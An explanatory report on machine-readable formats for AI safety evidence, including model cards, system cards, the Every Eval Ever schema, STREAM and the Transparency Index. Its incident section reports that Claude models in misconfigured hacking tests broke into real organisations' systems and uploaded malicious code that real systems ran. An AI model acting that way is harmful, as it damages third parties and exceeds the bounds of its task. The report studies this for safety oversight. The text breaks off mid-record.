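# Machine-readable formats for AI safety evidence, and what such formats have achieved in other fields

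## What a standard format for safety evidence is supposed to do

Companies that build large AI models publish safety evidence, which is material meant to show how safe or dangerous those models are. It includes test results, descriptions of the model and its safeguards, arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable, and incident reports. They publish most of it as prose, either in a model card (a short description of a trained model, its uses, test results and limits) or in a system card (a longer report on a deployed AI system). Each company arranges these documents in its own way, and few follow a common schema, which is a published list of fields with rules for filling them in.

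Researchers, standards bodies and software companies have proposed putting the same evidence into machine-readable form, so that a program can find each item by its field name without interpreting sentences. Other industries already do this. Software vendors, for example, exchange bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. The definition in the EU's 2019 Open Data Directive fits the AI case well enough. Under it, a format is machine-readable if software can "easily identify, recognise and extract specific data" from it. Digital files that make extraction difficult do not count.

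### Who reads the evidence

Readers use safety evidence for different purposes. A regulator has to judge whether a company has followed the law, or whether a release needs a closer look. Outside evaluators, such as academic groups and government AI safety institutes, want enough detail to repeat a test or find its flaws. A company building a product on someone else's model must decide whether the model suits the job and which safeguards to add. The public, mostly through journalists and campaign groups, wants to know what the risks are and who is responsible for them.

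One document rarely serves all of these people. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) draws on decades of work in corporate sustainability reporting and argues that benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found similar differences when they interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff for *Evaluation Cards*. The technical people wanted to see exactly which test settings were missing, while the policy people had little time and wanted a plain takeaway.

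Their solution was to store each result once and display it in two ways. A researcher sees a list of the missing settings by name, while a policy reader sees "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends publishing both machine-readable and human-readable versions. So, at least in these proposals, the data file is an addition to the prose report, and policymakers aren't expected to read it.

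### One test result, written twice

Suppose a company tests an invented model, Model M, on 60 hacking tasks. In each task the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. It succeeds in 18. The company's PDF report contains this sentence:

> In our cybersecurity evaluation, Model M solved 18 of 60 hacking tasks in an isolated environment, which we consider a moderate level of capability.

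The company could also publish the result in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that almost any programming language can read:

```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "hacking-60/model-m/2026-09-14",
  "model": "example-lab/model-m",
  "evaluator_relationship": "first_party",
  "eval_library": "in-house",
  "metric": "tasks_solved",
  "lower_is_better": false,
  "score": 18,
  "max_score": 60,
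  "attempts_per_task": 1,
  "max_tokens": 200000,
  "internet_access": false
}
```

Several of the field names come from the schema in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which also published a large public collection of AI test results. The full schema has more fields and nests them. Here "first_party" means that the developer ran the test itself, and "max_tokens" limits how much text the model may produce.

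A person can learn the main result from either version, but a program with ten thousand such records can do more with the JSON. It can find every hacking result that a developer reported about its own model, compare Model M with its predecessor, and list the records that have no entry for attempts per task. The "lower_is_better" field also keeps the program from misreading a score such as 0.31, which is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but bad on a test of programming.

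The "eval_library" field records the name of the software that ran the test, which can affect the score. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, a language model with two published scores on the same multiple-choice benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because they came from different testing software. A reader who had only the two numbers might have concluded that one of them was an error, or that the model had changed.

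*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, proposes a system card in the form of a JSON file that a company's release software would read. The software would block a launch if the file lacked a security contact, or if it listed a known hazard without recording whether anyone had dealt with it. Purchasing departments could use the same file to fill in supplier questionnaires, and compliance staff could use it to build an inventory of the company's AI systems and check for outdated entries.

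Language models now read PDFs competently, so some of this work no longer needs a special format. Reuel and colleagues themselves take their descriptions of benchmarks from a tool in which a language model reads papers and code repositories, drafts a structured card, and passes it to a factual check. But extraction only recovers what an author wrote down. The sentence about Model M omits the number of attempts, and a reader could easily miss the omission because prose has no empty slot where the number should be. A careful author could have included the number in the sentence, but a schema lets a program detect when an author has left it out, whether through carelessness or evasion.

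### Three things called a standard

Arguments about "standards" for AI safety evidence often confuse three things. A disclosure rule determines what a company must report, for instance that it must publish Model M's hacking result before release. A testing rule determines how to get the result, including which 60 tasks to use, how many attempts to allow and how to isolate the computers. A data format determines only how to record the result. Standards bodies have long distinguished between these. HZN's *Types of standards*, a list from Croatia's national standards body, has eight kinds, including the "standard on data to be provided", the "testing standard" and the "interface standard", which covers compatibility where two systems meet. A data format is closest to an interface standard.

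Any of them can exist without the others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed minimum transparency requirements under which a company would publish "a system card or similar documentation" whenever it deploys a new model. This is a disclosure rule, and an ordinary PDF would satisfy its wording. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more detailed disclosure rule that lists what a model report should contain about tests for chemical and biological dangers. NIST is preparing a draft on testing and evaluation, separate from the documentation draft by Amironesei and Dunietz. The schema from Batzner and colleagues is a data format with neither kind of rule attached, and it accepts whatever results people choose to contribute.

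Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* that the EU's AI Act and the main international management standard for AI set out what an organisation must be able to demonstrate, but provide no machine-readable format for demonstrating it.

Confusing a file format with a testing rule or a disclosure rule leads people to expect too much from the format. If a rival company also reported 18 out of 60 in the same JSON format, but on a much easier set of tasks, the fields would match and comparing the scores would still be worthless, because no testing rule made the tasks equivalent. And if Model M had solved 55 tasks and no disclosure rule applied, its developer could have published nothing.

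### From a test run to a decision

The Model M result can make people safer only if someone produces the record, someone publishes it, and a reader finds it, checks it, and acts on it.

According to Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, most teams write their compliance documents by hand, separately from the code that trains the model, so an auditor who asks for proof gets evidence that is six months old. They and the Red Hat group both want software to generate the record as the system is built, which would at least keep it current.

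Publishing a full description of a hacking or pathogen test could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. A data format can include a field that points to this statement, but someone still has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

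The record should be easy to find but often isn't. Amironesei and Dunietz ask for documents to be kept in intuitive places, with descriptive metadata and as few approvals as possible needed to access them. A common format helps most at this step, because search depends on everyone using the same names for the same things. It also helps with part of the next step, which is checking the record.

A format cannot make anyone act on the evidence. A regulator who sees Model M's successor go from 18 tasks to 40 might demand a second test by outsiders, and a customer might add a filter or choose a different model. If the regulator has no power to demand anything, or no staff to read the file, the file's quality makes no difference to safety.

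### Valid, complete and true

Checking a record can mean testing whether it is valid, complete, or true. A valid record follows the schema, a complete one has the important fields filled in, and a true one has correct contents.

Software can test validity with very little effort. The validator that Batzner and colleagues built confirms that the required fields are present, that each holds the right type of data, and that entries come from the permitted list where one exists. If a schema calls for a number, a Model M record with the score "eighteen" would fail, but a wrong number would still pass, such as a 48 entered by someone who had misread the log.

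Completeness takes more judgement, because someone must first decide which fields matter. Batzner and colleagues deliberately require very few, so that their collection can include older and less complete results. Under a similarly permissive schema, Model M's record would stay valid if the company deleted the line about attempts, even though a model that solves 18 tasks on the first try is much more skilled than one that solves 18 when given twenty tries at each. Reuel and colleagues calculate a completeness score for each benchmark but caution that it reflects "adequacy not rigor", since a benchmark can have every field filled and still be a poor test.

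Truth is the hard requirement to meet, and a real case matches the last line of Model M's record. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests that the company ran with an outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. While looking for their targets, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

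If anyone had written a JSON record of those tests at the time, they would have set "internet_access" to false in good faith. The record might well have been complete, and every validator would have accepted it, but it would have been wrong. The test score would have been suspect too, since a model with internet access can look things up. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July by going through 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar event. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic reported a much larger scan, in which software searched transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. By then Anthropic had counted four incidents.

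Software did much of the checking here, so the episode doesn't count against machine-readable data in general. But the software searched the raw log of the model's actions, which the company and its partners hold. Inspecting a summary record would not have revealed the open connection.

### The case for fixed formats, and the case against

People who favour standard formats argue that these formats make safety evidence easier to scrutinise. Amironesei and Dunietz report strong indications, mostly from industry, that standard documentation would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues similarly for a common schema for describing safety tests, and warns that without one, teams miss test cases and misunderstand a system's known problems.

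The other claim is that a shared format exposes omissions, and there is hard evidence for it. Reuel and colleagues merged about 100,000 published results into one schema. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could compare a developer's figure with an outsider's. No single system card or leaderboard could have revealed either pattern. The merged data do not show that any developer filled a gap after seeing it.

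Sceptics reply that if a regulator or customer counts filled fields, companies will concentrate on filling them, starting with the easiest, and staff will spend time on paperwork that they might have spent designing better tests. A form's questions are also fixed in advance, so it may have no place for an odd and worrying behaviour that no committee foresaw, which a prose report could easily describe. Some advocates of structure report similar problems. Reuel and colleagues concede that forms and checklists have imposed a heavy burden, duplicated work between teams and seen little uptake, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that compliance is already a documentation exercise in most organisations. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who want standard disclosure formats, observe that companies often report the programmes they have in place, when readers more often need to know where the risks lie.

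The merged results also give some support to the idea that people fill in the easy fields first. Every benchmark had a score, but none had a link to a plan registered before the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them. But hardly any of these reports were written with the schema in mind, so they can't show what the same people would report if they had a form to fill in.

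A format's effect depends heavily on what happens when a field is left empty. Reuel and colleagues show the gap to readers but assign no grade or pass mark, so a company has little reason to pad the record or to improve it. The Red Hat proposal would block the launch, which puts real pressure on the company. But it would also block the launch if the company honestly reported an unfixed hazard, while a false entry would get through until someone checked the logs.

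## Model cards and system cards

The model card began as a one- or two-page form, and the first examples described small models that each did a single job. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it after outsiders had found serious faults in commercial AI, including face recognition software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn almost nothing about such faults from the software's documentation. Electronic components, by contrast, come with datasheets that show how they perform under different conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted the same for AI models. Above all, they wanted developers to break down test results by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, because a model can perform well on average and still fail for one group.

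They proposed nine sections and filled them in for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | Purpose | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, type of model and licence, so that readers can match a known bug to the right version | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses to avoid | Photo effects and descriptions for blind people; not for judging emotion |
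| Factors | Whatever might change the model's accuracy, and which of these the developer tested | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting not tested |
| Metrics | The error measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the cut-off score for a "yes" | Four error rates, at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and why the developer chose them | A public collection of celebrity photographs |
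| Training data | The same for the training data or, if that is confidential, at least the mix of groups in it | A separate part of the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Many false "smiles" among older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them | All the faces belong to public figures |
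| Caveats and recommendations | Anything the other sections missed, such as untested groups | No results by race; only two genders in the data |

An overall error rate would have hidden the problem with older men. The second example covered two versions of a filter for toxic comments. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated them much more evenly, so a buyer needed to know which version a card described.

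The nine sections were a loose template. Developers could adapt them, and Mitchell and colleagues did not specify what type of answer each section needed. They thought a card was only as reliable as the person who wrote it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

### The part that software can read

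Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, made the model card routine and made a small part of it machine-readable. Each model on the site has a folder of files, and the README file in that folder serves as its card. At the top of the file the author can put a block of named fields in YAML, a format much like JSON with less punctuation. For an invented comment filter it might look like this:

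```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
language: en
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: example-lab/small-text-model
datasets:
  - example-lab/forum-comments
metrics:
  - accuracy
---
```

The author writes the rest of the card in ordinary prose below the second row of dashes. The site's software reads only the block. It lets visitors search for English-language text classifiers with a particular licence, and it uses "base_model" to link a modified model to the one it came from. Optional fields can hold benchmark scores and the carbon emissions from training. Intended uses, limitations and risks go in the prose, with any headings the author chooses or none.

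*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section headings in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Licence information appeared under eight, even though the header has a single field for it. The team used software to group headings with similar meanings, so the exact counts depend on how it grouped them. Still, a program that collected every section called "Intended Use" would miss the usage information in any card that used another name.

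### What developers write in their cards

The largest study of card contents is Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, and its data are now four years old. On October 1, 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so most users were at least getting a model with some documentation. The contents were lopsided:

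| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures overstate how much the cards document, because the researchers' software looked for keywords and could count a section as filled when it contained very little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, which is about 4% of all cards, though some authors may have put their scores elsewhere.

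Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 used standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that write part of a model's card while building the model. People seem to have written about emissions themselves in fewer than 100 of the 32,111 cards. Automation can fill in a field with little effort, but it works best for things that software can measure. A training tool can estimate how much energy it used, but it can't determine that a hospital shouldn't use the finished model for diagnosis.

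In the newer sample of 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including hobbyists', while the newer study picked a small and varied set, so comparing the two doesn't show whether cards have improved since 2022.

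Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether adding cards affects model downloads. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending around 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group.

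Downloads of the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. The first batch gained 2.2%, no better than the 2.4% in its control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have held the first batch back, but this is not very convincing, since Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads. An experiment on 42 models can't establish much more than that a good card may attract some users. Downloads are also a poor measure of safety. The experiment did not measure whether people who read the new cards avoided a misuse or chose a model that suited their purpose better.

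### From the model to the deployed system

Most people use leading AI models through products that add filters and sometimes other models. A system card covers the model and these additions together. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, for instance, describes a research assistant that uses one model to do the work and a second, smaller one to summarise the first one's reasoning, and OpenAI tested both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor for the company's image generator that checks input text and images, then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

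Any data format for test results has to record whether the developer tested the model alone or the whole product. A test of the bare image model reveals little about what an ordinary user can get out of the product, and a test of the product understates what someone who got round the monitor could do with the model. The Hugging Face header was designed to describe a model that people download, and has no field for the safeguards around it.

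System cards have also grown far beyond the two-page maximum that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in model cards. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*. Free Systems is a group that converts system cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting. It had covered 28 cards from nine laboratories by autumn 2026.

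These documents are hard to compare, and hacking tests are one example. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five leading models from 2025. They list cybersecurity stress tests for OpenAI's GPT-5 and cyber ranges, which are practice networks for the model to attack, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the other three, the closest topics in the review are broader: "dual-use risk" for xAI's Grok 4.1, "frontier-safety considerations" for Google's Gemini 3 and "critical risks" for Meta's Llama 4. Anyone comparing the five models' hacking ability would have to search each document separately and would find different tests.

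*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a hacking exercise through skill or repeated a solution from its training data.

Even a single company may not keep to one layout. OpenAI's deep research card has a table that pairs each risk with a mitigation, while the Images 2.0 card lists the points where the monitor can block a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* begins with what has changed since version 2.0, which is that more realistic pictures could make more convincing deepfakes, and then describes the layers of protection. This last approach is probably the most helpful for someone who read the previous card, but a program would still have to extract the information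 from prose.

No leading laboratory appears to publish its system card as structured data. Of the five documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, four were PDFs and Meta's was a web page. OpenAI has since added a little structure. The card it released in November for a child-safety classifier gives each section its own web address, alongside the usual PDF (OpenAI, 2026). Software can therefore go straight to the "Known limitations" section, but it still has to interpret the prose there.

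### What happens when companies get a fixed list of questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some evidence on whether a form makes companies disclose more. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company has disclosed the computing power it used for training. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers gathered public information, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports covering all 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that took part in both years released something new.

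A fixed list of questions with a published score led companies to disclose information they had kept private. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 edition covered companies willing to submit a report, and these were probably more open to begin with.

The average then fell back to about 41 in the newest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Six of the 13 companies had not prepared a report, so the researchers again collected the information themselves. One of the six was Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records that Meta took part and still fell from 60 to 31.

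Part of the fall is because the researchers rewrote the Index's indicators for 2025 and added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, so the 2024 and 2025 averages measure somewhat different things. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an answer did not always earn a point. The first question is about how the company acquires its training data. The researchers gave the answer zero points. It comes from OpenAI's system card and mentions public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers.

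The choice of questions also affects which companies look transparent. Mamirov and colleagues published their own scores in the same month as the Index. xAI scored about 80% in theirs and 14 out of 100 in the Index. Nearly half of their score depends on safety tests and severe risks, while the Index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, which companies are especially reluctant to discuss. The teams also graded differently. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether a document covered each topic in detail, which cost less than $3 for 50 models, whereas the Index team reviewed the information by hand.

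### A minimum set of fields, and the trouble with keeping one

Mamirov and colleagues propose that developers of all high-impact models report 20 to 30 core fields, including the intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers would keep their existing cards and publish the core fields as JSON alongside them. The team decided against designing a new framework because they thought there were too many already, and against a single worldwide standard because they thought governments would take too long to agree on one.

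The main objection, raised by sceptics, is that no committee can foresee every risk. This objection is stronger for frontier models because their risks change so fast. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe the same tension when they ask how AI companies can make their disclosures comparable "while remaining nimble".

The scoring list that Mamirov and colleagues drew up already has this problem. They noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5's documentation includes investigations of reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly) and of the risks from models that act as agents, but their list has no line for either. It does have lines for jailbreaks, sycophancy and deception, none of which appeared in the 2018 template. The Index's original indicators were used for only two editions, and replacing them made its scores harder to compare from year to year.

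But the objection applies much more to some parts of a model card than to others. The 2018 template included developer, version, date, intended use and test data, and readers still need them all, along with the conditions behind each test score. The list of risks, however, goes out of date. A sensible schema would keep the first group fixed, put the risks in a separate list with its own version number, and leave room for free text about anything new. Mamirov and colleagues ask for an extensible schema but don't work out who would extend it or how often.

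Sceptics also fear that companies will write for the score. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* gives the same warning, citing Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Mamirov and colleagues accept that a company could concentrate on the heavily weighted sections, but answer that their graders reward detail and that comparison with other companies would expose padding. They may be right, but they did not test the graders on documents written to score well.

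### The card for a child-safety classifier

OpenAI's November 2026 classifier, which estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, was the first of its kind to have a model card, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Platforms already recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to detect new ones. ROOST makes free safety software and was OpenAI's launch partner, so it had reasons to view the release favourably.

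The card includes results by age, race and sex, as Mitchell and colleagues had recommended in 2018. Eight days after the card's release, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) used those results to point out a serious disparity. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. The article calls on OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate an improvement. Its authors include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card paper, and Camille François of ROOST.

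The card also helps with practical decisions. A platform has to choose how confident the classifier must be before it flags an image, and how many people to hire to review the flags. To make these choices, it needs to know the classifier's precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on a real platform.

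Suppose, for example, that a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, 900 of its 901 flags are right. Now suppose a platform receives ten million images, of which 100 are abusive. The classifier flags 90 of those and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. A platform that had planned its staffing around the test result would have far too few people to review the flags.

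OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and had not been tested on video. All of this depended on OpenAI's decision to test each group separately and publish the results, not on a machine-readable format, since the card is a set of web pages and a PDF. Like the smile detector, the classifier does one narrow job, so a short list of fields is much easier to draw up for it than it would be for GPT-6 Astra.

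A common format would be more valuable if more developers published model cards to compare. Rodriguez and colleagues could not tell whether rival classifiers protect Black children any better, because their developers have published no cards. ROOST is trying to make missing cards harder to ignore. Its review tool, Coop, shows a model card for every outside classifier that a platform connects to it, even if all the fields are empty.

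## Evaluation results as data records

Most of the numbers in a system card are test results, and a result is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. An evaluation record is a data file that stores the result with those conditions.

In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The older o1 had also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points to the answer format as a possible explanation. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question, which may have been too easy to show improvement, while SecureBio asked for all the correct answers, which is much harder. OpenAI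 also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI hadn't concealed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's o3 report.

### What can move a score

Many settings affect a score, including the answer format and the version of the model. A company may test an early version or one with the safeguards switched off. Safeguards should lower scores on dangerous tasks, since the model refuses some of them, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions two tests in OpenAI's o1 report where the version with safeguards scored higher.

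Models that act as agents also need a scaffold, the program that lets them run commands and work in steps. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on a test of reproducing published research. Switching from one to the other substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. The token limit also affects results, since an agent that runs out of tokens fails a task it might have finished. When a model grades the answers, it may give higher scores to those from its own model family.

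Giving a model more attempts at each task can raise its score greatly or leave it unchanged. Model M solved 18 of 60 hacking tasks with one attempt at each. If it had a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, five attempts per task would raise its expected score to about 50. If it could always solve the same 18 tasks and never the other 42, its score would stay at 18. The total of 18 fits both cases, so a reader needs to know the number of attempts and preferably the result for each task.

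Two runs of the same benchmark may not use the same questions. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's testing software, and compared the results with HELM's published records question by question. This exposed two problems that an average score would have hidden. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the published answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers.

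### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM presents a checklist for chemical and biological tests, with criteria in six groups. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies were consulted about the checklist.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test addresses; which scores would suggest that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
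| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an AI grader, which model, how it graded and whether anyone checked it |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance) | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards and attempts to get round them; prompts, tools, sampling and resource limits |
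| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum score; statistical uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | For a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and how the test was run; otherwise, why there was none and what replaced it |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; predictions for the near future; time allowed for analysis before release; notable disagreements |

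On each criterion, a report earns one point for full compliance, half a point for meeting the minimum and zero otherwise. For statistical uncertainty, a confidence interval meets the minimum, and full compliance also requires the number of runs. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A badly designed test can still earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for outsiders to find the faults.

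Reed and colleagues, three of STREAM's eight authors, applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all predate it. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini report.

Taken together, the reports did better, with at least one partly or fully meeting 16 of the 23 criteria (the count falls from 28 because some criteria are alternatives). The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They had no sample questions, no adequate list of elicitation methods, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

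Google's report also left out human scores, which made it hard to tell how worrying its results were. The other two reports gave human scores for the virology test. Google's compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which the new model somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. They note that one comparison is uneven, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and the model took the easier one.

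As of late 2026, no AI company appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, so the main evidence of its use is this assessment by its own authors. STREAM is also a standard for prose. A developer could easily record the number of questions in a data field, but would still need a paragraph to explain why it thinks a test is relevant to bioterrorism. Grading also takes judgement. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements.

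### The Every Eval Ever schema

The schema from Batzner and colleagues requires much less explanation, and software can check the format of its records. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. Each record covers one run of a test and can hold several scores.

| Field | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version`, `evaluation_id` | The version of the schema and a unique name for the run | Yes |
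| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the test ran | No |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | When someone created the record | Yes |
| `source_metadata` | Whether the result came from a document or a direct run, who supplied it, and the tester's relationship to the developer | Yes |
| `eval_library` | The testing software and its version | Yes |
| `model_info` | The model, its developer and, optionally, the service that ran it | Yes |
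| `evaluation_results` | A list of scores, each with the next four entries | Yes |
| – `evaluation_name`, `source_data` | The benchmark and the source of its questions | Yes |
| – `metric_config` | How to read the score, including whether lower is better | Yes |
| – `score_details` | The score and, optionally, its uncertainty | Yes |
| – `generation_config` | Temperature (how random the output is), token limit, prompt, tools and similar settings | No |
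| `detailed_evaluation_results` | A link to a second file with one row per question | No |

Most of the settings that can change a score belong in `generation_config`, which is optional. Batzner and colleagues found 31 source formats in their collection and calculated how often each one supplied each field. On average, the formats supplied the model's name 100% of the time, the number of questions 30%, and the temperature and token limit 23% each. The low figures are partly because the collection accepts old results from papers and leaderboards.

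Model names are still inconsistent. In the list of the most tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has another 604. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice. A program that searched for one spelling would miss a large share of such a model's results, and the collection's count of 22,235 models is probably too high.

By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results. It supplies data to the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can send a score to the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. The AI project for Drupal, an open-source website platform, has proposed using the schema for its test results. Leading AI developers have contributed very little directly. A breakdown of about 230,000 runs by source organisation attributes 108 to Google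 DeepMind and does not list OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Inspect logs

People are more likely to record settings if they don't have to type them. Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes a log of each run. According to Batzner and colleagues, the main parts of a log are:

- `eval`: the task, dataset, model, software versions and generation settings
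- `plan`: the steps the testing software followed
- `results`: the overall scores
- `stats`: start and finish times and summary counts
- `samples`: what happened on each question, including the model's messages and use of tools
- `reductions`: the combined score for each question, where there were several scores to combine

By default, Inspect saves each log as a compact binary file with the extension `.eval`. It can also save logs as JSON, and UK AISI's *Log Files* advises programmers to read both formats through Inspect's own functions. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes commands that print any log as JSON or read only its header. The header omits the individual questions, so reading it alone saves time with very large files.

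Outside groups use these logs too. Transluce's *Inspect* guide explains how to load them into Docent, the organisation's tool for examining what AI agents did. Batzner and colleagues wrote a converter that turns an Inspect log into an Every Eval Ever record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* contains results from Inspect runs by Arcadia Impact, an outside evaluator, among them a score for xAI's Grok 2 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants.

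That score is 0.03846, which could mean one success in 26 tasks or four in 104. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 19% in the first case and from about 1.5% to 9.5% in the second. A reader therefore needs the number of tasks as well as the score.

### Model M's result as a full record

Here is Model M's result in the Every Eval Ever layout, with some names and nesting simplified:

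```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "hacking-60/model-m/2026-09-14",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-09-14",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1789430400",
  "source_metadata": {
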